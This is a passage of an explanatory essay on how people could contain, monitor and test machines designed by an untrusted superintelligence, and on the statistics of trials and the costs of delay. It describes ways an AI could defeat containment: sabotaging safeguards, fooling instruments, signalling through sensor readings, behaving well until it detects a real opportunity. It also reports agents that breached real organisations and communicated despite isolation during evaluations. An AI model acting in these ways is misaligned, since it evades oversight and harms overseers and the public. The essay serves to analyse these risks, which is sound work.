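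Their argument makes an accidental plague of machines much less likely, but it doesn't rule out rapid growth. Drexler told Smalley that one of these factories could make more factories. People could at least count desktop machines and cut off their supplies, which they couldn't do with microscopic machines in the soil.

Some manufacturers might still want machines that copy themselves, because they could be cheap. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, would keep these in a controlled setting and let only simpler products leave. They use the example of a medical device for the human body, which would be smaller and more efficient if it didn't also have to carry the equipment for copying itself. Freitas and Merkle also describe guidelines that they helped the Foresight Institute to draft in 1999 and 2000. Two of the suggested safeguards make a self-copying machine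 depend on people:

- The machine needs an artificial "vitamin" that doesn't exist in nature, so it can't copy itself outside.
- The machine receives its instructions by broadcast and stops copying itself when the broadcast stops.

The guidelines also recommend encrypting any building instructions that a machine carries, so that a single copying error would turn them into nonsense and the machine would fail. In a living thing, by contrast, a small error can produce a slightly different creature that still works, which is how evolution begins.

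All these safeguards depend on the designer not sabotaging them. To help the machine escape, a superintelligence could secretly give it a way to make the vitamin it is supposed to need from outside.

### Enclosures for designs from an untrusted system

Barstad's suggestions address this situation. He wants the enclosure to stop machines from copying themselves outside it even if people are wrong about many details of how the machines work. He also wants the construction to be slow "by chemical necessity". A reaction that can only run slowly gives people time to respond whatever the machine does, while a speed limit in software might fail or be changed.

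Suppose the machines unexpectedly start copying themselves, and the staff's equipment needs ten minutes to detect and destroy them. In that time, their number will grow by about 12 per cent if it doubles every hour, but more than a thousandfold if it doubles every minute.

The staff would continuously measure the construction and compare it with a prediction. If the two differed, the equipment would automatically turn everything in the enclosure into plasma, a gas so hot that its atoms lose electrons. The prediction would have to be precise, and might come from the kind of simulator that Barstad wants for checking designs. The staff would also have to tolerate false alarms. An instrument that takes a reading every second takes about 2.6 million a month, so a false-alarm rate of one in a million readings would destroy two or three good experiments a month. The staff would be tempted to make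 the trigger less sensitive, and might then miss a real warning.

Barstad's ideas for the walls include layers of different materials, extreme cold, and magnets combined with a vacuum. People could also run the experiment in space. He offers these as vague ideas for others to improve. Layering makes sense because a machine that could get through one material might not get through the next. Extreme cold would deprive it of the energy that many reactions need. The carbon experiments in Ottawa already take place in a vacuum and extreme cold, although the researchers use these conditions for the chemistry, not to contain a dangerous product.

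He would also tell the AI system nothing about the walls or the instruments, so that it couldn't design a machine to defeat them. The staff would instead ask for a machine that works in a wide range of conditions, so they shouldn't need to describe the enclosure.

That request could make an escape worse. A machine that works almost anywhere is more likely to work outside, which the vitamin is meant to prevent. The staff could reduce the conflict by asking for a machine that tolerates changes in temperature and vibration but stops without one artificial ingredient. They would still rely on secrecy that might not last. A superintelligence could guess that cautious people would use some enclosure and design a machine that behaves well until it detects sunlight or the gases in ordinary air.

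### Whether the instruments can be trusted

Barstad leaves open how to prevent a machine from fooling the instruments and how to stop the instruments from weakening the enclosure.

Today's experiments show how hard it is to watch something this small. In the Ottawa microscope, the molecules that build the structure also serve as the probes that image it. To check a finished structure, Cowie and colleagues move to a fresh molecule, take another picture and compare it with a simulated one. Blue and colleagues say that pictures alone can't establish exactly what kind of bond has formed. In one case, the surface rearranged itself during a scan, perhaps because the microscope's electric field and current disturbed it.

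Nothing in those experiments was trying to mislead anyone. A machine designed by an untrustworthy system might appear normal on one instrument while doing something that instrument couldn't detect. Deception would be harder with several instruments that work on different principles, especially if the staff chose them after receiving the design. But no tests could rule out a hidden response to conditions the machine hadn't yet been exposed to.

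Instruments can weaken an enclosure because they need cables, windows or some other way to get a signal out. The signal may also carry more than the staff intend. A thermometer that reports one of 1,024 possible values every second sends out about 26 million bits in a month, more than three times the size of the one-megabyte design file. A machine that could control its own heat might use those readings to send a message. This would matter only if a person or another AI system could read the message and act on it. The staff could reduce the risk by recording less often, but then they would know less about what was happening inside.

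It is probably best to start with a few simple instruments whose signals travel only outward, and to keep the readings from the AI system that designed the machine. Withholding the readings would make it harder for the system to learn from one experiment how to defeat the next, but it would also prevent the system from helping the staff interpret anything strange they saw.

### What biology laboratories have learned

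Biologists faced a milder version of this problem in the 1970s, when they learned to combine DNA from different species. Nobody knew whether foreign genes could make a harmless bacterium dangerous. In February 1975, about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California to decide how the work should continue.

They agreed to match the containment to the estimated risk of each experiment. Low-risk work needed little more than good laboratory practice, while riskier work needed sealed cabinets, filtered air and restricted entry. The scientists also recommended using bacteria that couldn't survive outside the laboratory, which is the same idea as the vitamin. They advised against doing some experiments for the time being. The American government issued detailed rules in 1976 and relaxed them as evidence accumulated that most of the work was safer than people had feared. Freitas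 and Merkle roughly compare these rules to the Foresight guidelines, and quote the physicist Freeman Dyson's view that the guidelines may be too cautious but could be relaxed in the same way.

The scientists at Asilomar could roughly estimate risks because they knew a lot about the organisms they started with. The staff with the chip machine have no comparable knowledge to start from. If they followed the Asilomar approach, they would have to treat the unknown risk as high, and might have to class the machine with the experiments that nobody should do yet. Experience with harmless machines would be a poor reason to relax the rules, since an untrustworthy system could supply harmless designs until people relaxed them.

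High-containment laboratories sometimes fail, but nobody has a complete count of the failures. In 2014, the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity specialist Thomas Inglesby used American reports from 2004 to 2010 to estimate the risk at biosafety level 3, the second-highest level. They put the chance of a worker infection at about 0.2 per cent or more per laboratory per year. At 0.2 per cent, one laboratory has about a 2 per cent chance of an infection in ten years, and a thousand laboratories would have about two infections a year on average. The estimate is based on only four infections. Most such infections do not spread beyond the worker, so the chance of an outbreak is much lower.

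Some failures reach the outside world. In 2007, foot-and-mouth virus escaped from a research site at Pirbright in England and infected cattle on nearby farms. Investigators concluded that live virus had probably leaked from old drains into the soil, and that construction lorries had then carried it away on their wheels. Containment depended on the drains as well as on the laboratories' elaborate protection.

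These figures are more useful to the staff as a minimum than as an estimate of the failure rate for a machine designed by a superintelligence. They show how often people make mistakes when containing viruses, which don't plan an escape or look for a broken drain. They can't give the actual rate, because such a machine might do both.

### When the product has to leave

Containment protects people only while the product stays inside, and most products are useless there. For example, a chip-making machine is built to supply chips for use elsewhere. If the staff eventually sell the chips, containment will only have delayed the risk.

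One answer is to release only things that people can inspect completely. For example, if a dangerous machine made plain metal heat sinks, the staff could cut up a few, test the metal and release the rest. They couldn't clear a chip this way, because it might contain a hidden circuit. Keeping the copying machinery inside containment would prevent the chip from making more of itself, but the chip could still do harm in other ways.

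People can also be wrong about whether they have made a product safe. In 2015, the American Defense Department discovered that its laboratory at Dugway in Utah had been sending out live anthrax spores that staff believed they had killed with radiation. Over about a decade, the spores had reached nearly 200 laboratories. Nobody is known to have become ill. The live spores got out even though the laboratory's physical containment hadn't failed, because the staff trusted a procedure that didn't always work.

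So the staff with the chip machine would need a separate decision, with its own evidence, about everything that leaves the enclosure. A clean record inside could be part of that evidence, but on its own it would be weak for the same reason as the year of good behaviour on sealed computers.

Containment is still worth having, because it lets people watch a machine run before they depend on it. If the machine fails visibly inside, they lose an experiment and learn that the design was bad. Containment also gives them time. *Unbounding the Future* predicts that someone will eventually get around any regulation, and says the main purpose of regulation is to gain time for developing defences. The staff could use that time to take the machine apart and study it. If they learned how one of its processes works, they could design a simpler machine around it themselves, and the original would never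 have to leave containment.

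## What small safe trials show about a large one

Suppose the staff run the chip machine inside its enclosure once a day for 500 days, nothing goes wrong, and they want to know whether they can rely on it for a much larger job. They can use ordinary statistics to infer a good deal from these trials if the machine's faults occur at random, but they can infer much less if it was designed to behave differently when more is at stake.

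### How many clean trials it takes

If a machine fails with probability *p* in each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of *n* clean trials in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The staff can work out the failure rate at which this chance falls to 5 per cent. For more than a few dozen trials, it is very close to

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After 500 clean trials, the limit is 3/500, or 0.6 per cent. If the machine failed more often than that, it would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of getting through all 500. It may be much better than the limit, but the trials can't show that. A machine that fails once in a thousand runs would pass the same test about 61 per cent of the time.

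To bring the limit down to one in a million, the staff would need three million trials without a failure. At one a day, that would take about 8,200 years. A thousand copies of the machine could do it in about eight years, but the staff would be running a thousand machines that they don't understand. If a single trial failed, they would need about 4.7 million trials in total.

Aircraft makers have had this problem for decades. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, explain that aviation rules allow a catastrophic failure at most about once in a billion flight hours. Showing this by the 3/*n* rule would take three billion hours, or more than 340,000 years of flying. For design faults, such as software mistakes, Western regulators therefore ask manufacturers to show that they followed good engineering practice, rather than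 to demonstrate safety statistically.

### What driverless cars have shown

In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied the same arithmetic to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety*. In the United States, slightly more than one person died for every 100 million miles driven. A driverless fleet would have to cover 275 million miles without a death before anyone could be 95 per cent confident that its death rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

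Prior evidence can shorten the test. Bishop and colleagues cite a calculation in which 69 million miles would be enough, but only for someone already 90 per cent sure that the cars were a hundred times safer than the target. Most of the confidence then comes from whatever made that person so sure.

Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Alphabet, has driven about as far as Kalra and Paddock's test would require. It reports about 271 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, in and around Los Angeles, San Francisco, Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta. It calculates that its cars had 55 fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than average human drivers would have had over the same distance, a reduction of 95 per cent. That implies about three such crashes for Waymo and 58 for the human drivers.

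Waymo estimates the crash rate of human drivers from police reports and state records of miles driven. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) describes this method for the company's first 56.7 million rider-only miles. Waymo counts crashes regardless of who was at fault. According to an earlier edition of its comparison, the human figures cover surface streets, so they are a poor guide to motorways.

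This is good evidence, with some limits. Waymo made the comparison itself and decides where its cars go. With only three crashes, chance alone means the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85 to 99 per cent, even if the human estimate is exactly right. The category also combines deaths with serious injuries, which are much more common, so the comparison can't answer the narrower question Kalra and Paddock asked.

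Results from a single city are even weaker evidence. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026) quotes Waymo as saying that its cars had no serious crashes in Atlanta, while a typical driver would have had about 1.2 over the same miles. But a typical driver would also have had none about 30 per cent of the time.

Waymo can learn from its record because next week's journeys will resemble last week's, and because people remain alive to count the crashes. A serious crash is terrible for the people in it, but the company can still investigate, repair the software or take every car off the road.

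### Making each step larger than the last

Waymo began carrying passengers on a small scale before it had 271 million miles of evidence. It expanded as the record grew, so much of the evidence came from the service itself. Bishop and colleagues call this "confidence bootstrapping" and work out how large each step can be. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) reports that they regard the practice as inevitable, because any claim of very high safety has a real chance of being wrong.

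A safety argument can be flawed however carefully people check it, and most of the risk from such flaws comes in the early steps. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, give the Boeing 737 MAX and the Fukushima nuclear plant as examples. In workshop slides, Strigini (2025) imagines that 90 per cent of newly certified airliner models crash at most once in ten million flights, while the other 10 per cent crash once in a hundred flights. A passenger who knows nothing else about a new model faces about a one in 1,000 risk of a crash on a flight, nearly all of it from the bad models. But a bad model has less than a 1 per cent chance of completing 500 flights safely, so after 500 flights without a crash, the passenger's risk is below one in 100,000.

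In the simplest version of the calculation by Bishop and colleagues, people begin with some confidence, *P*, that a machine has no dangerous fault at all. They have run it for a while without an accident, and now want to run it for *k* times as long. If *s* is the chance that a faulty machine would have survived the first period, the chance of a clean second period is

(*P* + (1 − *P*) × *s*ᵏ⁺¹) ÷ (*P* + (1 − *P*) × *s*)

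Nobody knows *s*, so Bishop and colleagues use the value that gives the lowest confidence. Suppose the staff are 90 per cent confident that the chip machine has no fault, and it has run cleanly for 100 days. The worst possibility for the next 500 days is a fault that strikes about once in 270 days, because it would probably have stayed hidden so far but would probably appear during those 500 days. Even then, the staff can be 94 per cent confident of 500 more clean days.

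The next step can't be much larger than the last unless people were already confident before they began:

| Length of the next period, compared with the clean period so far | Confidence needed beforehand to be 95% sure of no accident |
|---|---|
| One fifth as long | 50% |
| Equally long | 82% |
| 5 times as long | 92% |
| 100 times as long | 95% |

In the last row, the clean record has added almost nothing. If the staff went straight from one machine in an enclosure to a hundred in factories, they would be relying almost entirely on their initial beliefs, which can be badly wrong. Bishop and colleagues recall that the first Ariane 5 rocket had a control system that was certain to destroy it.

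A growing fleet also uses up the evidence faster. In one of their examples, five vehicles run for two years without an accident, which justifies another 600 vehicle-months of driving. Those five vehicles would take ten years to use up this allowance. If the operator adds ten vehicles a month, the fleet will use it up in about ten months. Adding only three a month for the first year keeps the margin from falling below about 15 months.

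Machines that build more machines would be a harder case. Suppose their number doubles at regular intervals, and any amount of clean operation justifies five times as much further operation. The total amount of operation also doubles at each interval, so the allowance always runs out after about 2.6 doublings (the base-2 logarithm of 6), however long the record becomes. The staff can therefore look about two and a half years ahead if the number doubles every year, but only about two and a half hours ahead if it doubles every hour.

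### A system that waits

The calculations so far assume that a dangerous machine is as likely to fail in a trial as in real use. But an untrustworthy AI system might behave well until it saw a good opportunity, as it could have done during the year on sealed computers. A machine it designed might do the same.

Suppose the staff think there is an 80 per cent chance that their system is reliable. They give 10 per cent to the possibility that it is clumsy and fails in 1 per cent of trials, and 10 per cent to the possibility that it is waiting. Clean trials change these probabilities as follows:

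| | Reliable | Clumsy | Waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any trials | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| After 100 clean trials | 85.4% | 3.9% | 10.7% |
| After 500 clean trials | 88.8% | 0.07% | 11.1% |
| After a million clean trials | 88.9% | 0% | 11.1% |

The trials are very good at ruling out clumsiness, since a clumsy system has only a 0.66 per cent chance of passing 500 of them (0.99⁵⁰⁰). But a waiting system and a reliable one are both certain to pass, so the trials can't distinguish between them. Passing all 500 even makes it slightly more probable that the system is waiting, because some of the probability removed from clumsiness shifts to waiting.

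The method of Bishop and colleagues wouldn't catch a waiting system either, because such a system never fails in a trial and would look like a machine with no fault. The staff could correctly predict thousands more clean trials and still face an 11 per cent risk the first time the system had its opportunity. Running the other 999,500 trials would hardly change that risk.

The 10 per cent figure is invented, and the result depends on it. If the staff had started with a one in a million probability of waiting, the trials would have raised it to about one in 900,000, and the staff might reasonably have gone ahead. The trials leave the estimate roughly unchanged, so the staff need some other reason to think that waiting is unlikely.

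### The first critical try

Yudkowsky uses the term "first critical try" for the first occasion on which an untrustworthy system could kill everyone, because nobody would be left to try again. One of his examples is a system that people have authorised to build nanotechnology. He restated the argument in May 2026, in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (artificial superintelligence). People can't find out whether someone will be honest with a billion dollars by lending them ten dollars, he writes, because an intelligent thief can tell which sum is worth stealing. A safe trial of an AI system has a similar limit, because the system may be able to tell the trial from the real occasion.

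He also argues that surprises happen even without deception. The American spacecraft Mars Observer cost $813 million and had travelled for eleven months when engineers lost contact with it, three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. The best guess is that fuel vapours had slowly leaked past a valve and exploded when the engine restarted. The engineers understood the physics, had flown other probes and could test parts in a vacuum chamber, but they couldn't reproduce eleven months of weightlessness on Earth.

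In *On first critical tries in AI alignment* (2024), Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher then at Open Philanthropy, points out that a critical try isn't always worrying. Sipping from a new bottle of water is one, because you couldn't learn from your mistake if the water contained a deadly poison, but the chance of poison is tiny. People have also done hard things on the first attempt, such as landing on the Moon, by practising in situations that were similar enough and less dangerous. Two months before the landing, the crew of Apollo 10 flew nearly the whole mission and turned back about 15 kilometres above the surface.

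Much of Carlsmith's worry is that people may have no equivalent for AI of Apollo 10, which rehearsed the Moon landing without touching down. Conditions on the Moon didn't depend on whether a mission was a rehearsal, but an AI might behave differently once it had a real chance to take control. In *Giving AIs safe motivations*, he says the central difficulty is that people can't test an AI's motives both safely and directly, because a direct test would mean giving it that chance and seeing whether it refused.

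Carlsmith also distinguishes being in danger from not knowing whether you are. The staff's system may never have been waiting, in which case they would be safe whatever they did, and the 11 per cent would reflect only their uncertainty. That would be little comfort beforehand, because they would still have to decide without knowing.

Christiano complained that Yudkowsky tends to move from "people must get this right the first time" to "people can't learn anything beforehand". Yudkowsky denies holding the second view. Several readers of his 2026 post concluded that the real dispute is over whether people can learn enough beforehand. One pointed out that the post doesn't settle this, because historical examples can't show how much of what people learn from weaker AI systems will carry over to a superintelligence. That criticism is fair, since careful preparation failed for Mars Observer but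 succeeded for Apollo.

### Whether weaker systems would give a warning

Sam Marks, an AI safety researcher, replied to Yudkowsky that an AI system might start trying to deceive people before it was good at it. Carlsmith similarly expects that people might catch AI systems attempting to take over and learn from the attempts. If capability grows gradually, the staff's superintelligence would have had weaker predecessors, some of which might have waited for an opportunity and misjudged it.

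This could reduce the risk considerably. Suppose a line of systems inclined to wait had an 80 per cent chance of revealing that inclination at an earlier stage, and people looked carefully and found nothing. After the 500 clean trials, the probability of waiting would then be about 2.4 per cent instead of 11.1. But the staff would need a good reason to believe the 80 per cent figure. They would also have to be sure that nobody had found a warning sign and trained the next system until the sign disappeared, since that training might remove only the visible signs and leave the motive.

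In a 2021 discussion with Yudkowsky, the AI researcher Richard Ngo described a related hope. He expected that people could build systems that understood science better than humans but had little inclination to pursue goals in the world, and that these systems could help solve alignment before anyone built the dangerous kind. Yudkowsky replied that alignment work would require an AI to write AI code and understand human psychology in great detail, which he considered more dangerous than designing nanotechnology. He was more open to a system that only proved theorems, if a proof could somehow save the world.

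Language models have since done much useful science and programming without attempting anything like a takeover, which gives Ngo's view some support. They have also become much better at pursuing goals on their own, so the gap he was counting on may be narrower than he hoped. The staff already have a superintelligence, so they can use its predecessors as evidence but can no longer choose to build the weaker helpers first.

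One reader of Yudkowsky's post asked whether an AI that tried to take over would also get only one chance. If so, the AI could misjudge its opportunity, just as people can misjudge its motives. A failed attempt would be a very clear warning, but another reader doubted that people would respond by permanently preventing further attempts.

### Looking for the motive directly

Researchers can look for signs of a hidden aim by studying the calculations inside a system, without waiting for it to act. Another reader of the post put much of their remaining hope in this method, because it could let people catch an otherwise fatal mistake in time.

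A single test that detected 90 per cent of waiting systems and wrongly flagged 5 per cent of reliable ones would be far more informative than another million clean trials. If the staff's system passed, the probability that it is waiting would fall from about 11 per cent to 1.3 per cent, and if it failed, the probability would rise to about 69 per cent.

The 90 per cent figure is hard to establish. Researchers could train weaker models to hide an aim and count how many of them the method finds. That would measure how well it works on those models, but a superintelligence might represent its aims differently or know how the method works. So the staff would again be using a small, safe trial to judge a larger and more dangerous case. The method would still help, particularly if several methods gave the same result and their developers had never used the results to train the system.

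### Making the trials look real

A waiting system might also give itself away if it mistook a trial for its opportunity. Suppose each of the 500 trials has an independent 1 per cent chance of fooling it. It would have a 0.66 per cent chance of getting through them all, the same as a clumsy system, and the probability that it is waiting falls to less than 0.1 per cent.

But the trials may all share a feature that reveals they are trials, such as a laboratory that is too tidy or a clock that never drifts. If there is a 50 per cent chance that the system has noticed such a feature, the probability that it is waiting falls only to about 5.9 per cent. More trials of the same kind won't help, just as adding checkers doesn't help if they all share a blind spot.

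Today's language models can often tell when people are testing them. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues showed models 1,000 conversations and records of tasks, some from tests and some from real use. Given one of each, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more likely to be a test about 83 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for people and 50 per cent for guessing.

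Recognising a test can also change what a model does. Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, trained OpenAI's o3 not to act covertly against its instructions. The training cut covert behaviour from 13 per cent of tests to 0.4 per cent. But the models often reasoned that they might be in a test, and when the researchers varied this belief, the models acted covertly less often if they believed they were being tested. Some of the improvement may therefore appear only in tests. Both studies used models from 2025, and newer ones may well be better at recognising tests.

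A convincing trial of the chip machine would be very hard to arrange, because the staff would have to make the system believe that its machine was running in a real factory with real customers. A superintelligence could ask for measurements and check whether they were consistent with one another, and a fake factory might fail that check. It might be easier to make real use look like another trial by giving the system the same limited information in both cases. A system that couldn't tell them apart would have to either hold back in both or take the risk in both.

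Uncertainty about whether a run is real would protect people only while the system itself remained unsure, and the system might have its own way to recognise the outside world. A system that expected never to be sure might also decide to act after a certain number of runs, in the hope that one of them was real.

### Tests that reached real systems

In 2026, several AI developers found that their tests were less isolated from the outside world than they had thought. In July, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of its agents (AI models that carry out tasks on their own) when some of them broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI found that its agents had probably been responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

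METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published an independent investigation in August. It found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had supposedly isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to learn how the evaluation scored them.

That is a problem for anyone who relies on counting trials. The 3/*n* rule assumes that each trial is independent, and 1,200 agents that share what they learn may be closer to one trial than to 1,200. It also weakens the case for Barstad's council of AI systems, which depends on people being able to keep the systems from communicating. These agents managed to communicate even though they were much less capable than a superintelligence.

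At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during evaluations that people had set up incorrectly. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that the cases went back to April, and that malicious software from one of the models had run on 15 systems. Anthropic therefore took months to discover that some of its trials had affected real organisations.

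Britain's AI Security Institute studied a similar danger in a simulation, using an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with some safeguards switched off. In 29.2 per cent of runs, the model completed an attack nobody had asked for, on simulated targets outside its task, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 per cent. The comparison suggests that a more capable model can be more likely to exceed its task, though two models are too few to establish a trend.

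These incidents support the people who expect warnings, because the models misbehaved in ways that investigators could discover, and none had waited for an opportunity to take over the world. But the incidents also show that a trial can cause the harm it was meant to measure if the boundary around it fails. A model that mistakes a real network for an exercise may do things it would otherwise refuse to do, and if it recognises an exercise, it may behave better than it would in a real situation. So the staff would need to know whether the system believed it was in an exercise, as well as what it did.

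### Keeping every step survivable

In *On first critical tries in AI alignment*, Carlsmith mainly suggests avoiding some critical tries. He defines a decisive strategic advantage as, roughly, an AI's ability to kill or disempower all humans if it tries. If no AI ever has that ability, people don't have to rely on an AI's motives to prevent the worst outcome, and they can learn from its failures.

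Carlsmith thinks people can and should aim to prevent any single AI from reaching that position, by keeping the rest of the world strong enough to stop it. It would be harder to prevent a group of AI systems from reaching it together, because people may need other AI systems to restrain the first one. If those systems could coordinate, they would become part of the threat. People might cut off communication between the systems, though Carlsmith doubts that this would work against highly superintelligent ones.

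The systems might also do enough damage without coordinating, if many of them misbehaved at about the same time. A war or a natural disaster could give them all the same opportunity, or one system could misbehave first and the others follow. If their failures were spread over years, people would have more time to notice each one and recover.

The same reasoning applies to the chips that the machine makes. One bad chip in a laboratory computer would do little harm, but millions of chips with the same hidden circuit could all respond to the same signal on the same day. Even a long series of chips that were harmless individually would therefore be very weak evidence that the chips were safe as a group. The staff could reduce this danger by selling the chips slowly, keeping them out of power stations and hospitals, and making sure that every important service could still run on older chips.

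The staff would also have to protect whatever they were relying on to recover. Yudkowsky gives the example of Viking 1, which had been working on the surface of Mars for six years when engineers sent it new software to manage its ageing battery. The update overwrote the program that pointed its antenna at Earth, so the engineers could no longer send a correction. The staff could lose their protection in the same way if they used the new chips in the computers that controlled their shutdown equipment.

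Carlsmith warns that people won't necessarily know when the first critical try is happening, and that more may follow. If each try had an independent 5 per cent chance of catastrophe, the chance of at least one would pass 50 per cent at the fourteenth try. Before each enlargement, the staff could at least describe the worst thing the machine might do and how they would recover from it without the system's help. If they couldn't describe a recovery, they would have to treat that step as a critical try, no matter how many earlier trials had gone well.

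## The costs of waiting and the costs of haste

The precautions described so far take time. Just running the chip machine once a day for 500 days would keep its chips from customers for more than sixteen months. Meanwhile, people would go without any benefits from the chips, and a rival laboratory might build a similar machine with fewer precautions. The staff have to weigh these drawbacks of waiting against the danger of starting too soon.

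### What physical use could be worth

If robots could do all the work of building more robots, the number of human workers would no longer limit production, and very fast growth could follow. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar call this growth an "industrial explosion" and describe three stages of it in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a rough research note from Forethought.

In the first stage, people still do the physical work, but AI systems direct them. Workers might wear cameras and microphones so that an AI system could advise them as they work. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this could raise output about tenfold, by multiplying rough gains of about 2 from better individual work, 3 from better-run firms, and 2 from office workers switching to manual jobs. The second factor comes from the gap between average firms and the best ones, and nobody has shown that good instructions alone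 can close it. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, language models gave novices no clear advantage on the core laboratory tasks. Newer models might help far more, but the tenfold figure is still a guess.

Robots replace the workers in the second stage. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that the number of robots could at first double in about a year, though their appendix ends with the looser phrase "a few years". They reach the estimate in two ways:

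- American manufacturing in 2022 used equipment and buildings worth about twice what it produced in a year, so it would need about two years to reproduce them. Davidson and Hadshar expect better management by AI to shorten this to a year or less.
- A humanoid robot that worked day and night, and twice as well as an average labourer, would do about $240,000 of work a year. If it cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. They lengthen this to between one and two years because the robots would also need new factories, then shorten it again because AI would replace the people who now design and manage production.

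The third stage is nanotechnology, which uses smaller machines that can copy themselves faster. Fruit-fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks, so Davidson and Hadshar take days or weeks as the fastest possible doubling time. The tiny, versatile machines this stage needs may be impossible to build.

They also expect growth to speed up. Based on how costs have fallen in other industries, they think the number of robots would double between one and five times before the growth rate itself doubled. If that took three doublings, and each of the first three took a year, the number of robots would double nine times, a 512-fold increase, in just over five years (3 + 1.5 + 0.75). This is a large extrapolation, because people ran those industries and most of them grew far more slowly.

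Fast growth also carries a risk. Davidson and Hadshar point out that an AI that wanted to overthrow people could do so sooner if it controlled many new factories.

### Binder's estimate from American industry

Damon Binder, a researcher at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), has made a more detailed estimate of the second stage. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, supposes that AI can do any work people can do, but adds no new science and no superintelligence. He then works out how fast a fully automated economy could grow:

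1. He starts with government tables of what each of 402 American industries bought from the others in 2017, such as the electricity and ore that go into aluminium. Other tables list the equipment and buildings that each industry uses.
2. He replaces the human workers with robots and computer chips, which the economy also has to produce.
3. He uses a method devised by the mathematician John von Neumann to find the fastest rate at which all the necessary industries can grow together.

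Suppose 100 tonnes of machines produce 100 tonnes of new machinery a year, and 30 tonnes of that replaces worn-out parts. The remaining 70 tonnes are extra machines, so the total grows by 70 per cent a year and doubles in about 16 months. Binder's calculation works out growth in the same way for hundreds of industries that depend on one another.

He finds that output could double roughly every year, or in well under two years once he includes construction time. Today's economy grows much more slowly because people consume about four-fifths of what it produces, and because there would be nobody to work in extra factories. An automated economy that reinvested only half its output would still double every 20 months.

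Binder infers that a country with a two-year lead would have four times the production of the country behind it (2²), including four times as many weapons. This assumes that production doubles every year in both countries, and that the country behind can't buy or copy what the leader has.

### Objections to these estimates

The first years would be slower, because hardly any of the necessary robots exist yet. Binder modelled this build-out separately and found that total production would take several years to double. Electricity generation would take about four years to double, and another two to double again. If total production took four years to double, a two-year lead at that stage would mean only about 1.4 times as much production.

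Another objection is that machines may never do some jobs. Binder replies that if people still had to do one task in twenty, workers from all the other jobs could move into that work, and production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of people. This holds only if those workers can learn the remaining jobs, which might be the hardest. He is less worried about raw materials, since mining makes up only about 1 per cent of output. Oil would run short, and an economy that gave up fossil fuels would take closer to two years to double.

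Robots might also be much less productive than the workers they replace. Binder calculates that even a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips would barely slow growth, so it would matter little if each job took ten robots. Today's systems can cost far more than ten times as much as a person doing the same task. Even with better control software, Astra needed about $13 of computing to stand three bottles upright, which someone earning $30 an hour might do in ten seconds, for about 8 cents. But that software had cut the cost by more than 90%, and Binder is describing a future AI that can do everything people can.

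Governments could forbid the robots. Binder thinks a ban would only move them elsewhere, because any country that allowed them would soon be far richer than its neighbours. He may be right, but input-output tables can't support this political prediction.

The estimates are too uncertain to plan around a particular doubling time. But they make it plausible that whoever automated production first could gain an enormous advantage within a few years, and that prospect may be enough to make people hurry.

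### What a year's delay costs

Superintelligent AI could also save lives. About 170,000 people die every day, according to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026). That is about 62 million a year, or 0.75 per cent of everyone alive.

Suppose that superintelligence would prevent all these deaths as soon as people used it, but might instead kill everyone. During a one-year delay, 0.75 per cent of people would die. For those now alive, the delay is worthwhile only if it cuts the risk that superintelligence kills everyone by more than about 0.75 percentage points. If the risk is 5 per cent today, a year's work would have to bring it down to about 4.3 per cent.

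The required cut is smaller when the risk is high, because some of those who died during the delay would have died in the catastrophe anyway. At a starting risk of 50 per cent, it is about 0.4 points. Other assumptions can change it much more:

| Assumption, with a small starting risk | Cut in risk that justifies a year's delay |
|---|---|
| Superintelligence prevents all deaths, and only people now alive count | 0.75 points |
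| The same, but it has only a one in ten chance of preventing the deaths | 0.075 points |
| It prevents all deaths, but a catastrophe would also rule out ten future lives for each person now alive | 0.07 points |
| It prevents all deaths, but a catastrophe would also rule out a thousand future lives for each person now alive | 0.00075 points |
| It doesn't lengthen anyone's life, but makes the remaining 40 years twice as good | 1.3 points |

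Someone who cares equally about future generations should therefore be willing to wait for a tiny improvement in safety. But even that person can't wait forever if other disasters could end civilisation in the meantime. Suppose that nuclear war or an engineered disease had a 0.1 per cent chance of ending civilisation each year, and superintelligence would remove that danger. A year's delay would then have to cut the AI risk by about 0.1 percentage points to be worthwhile. Binder weighed the two kinds of danger in an earlier paper, *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*. He was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and worried that selfish people who wanted to survive would accept a higher one.

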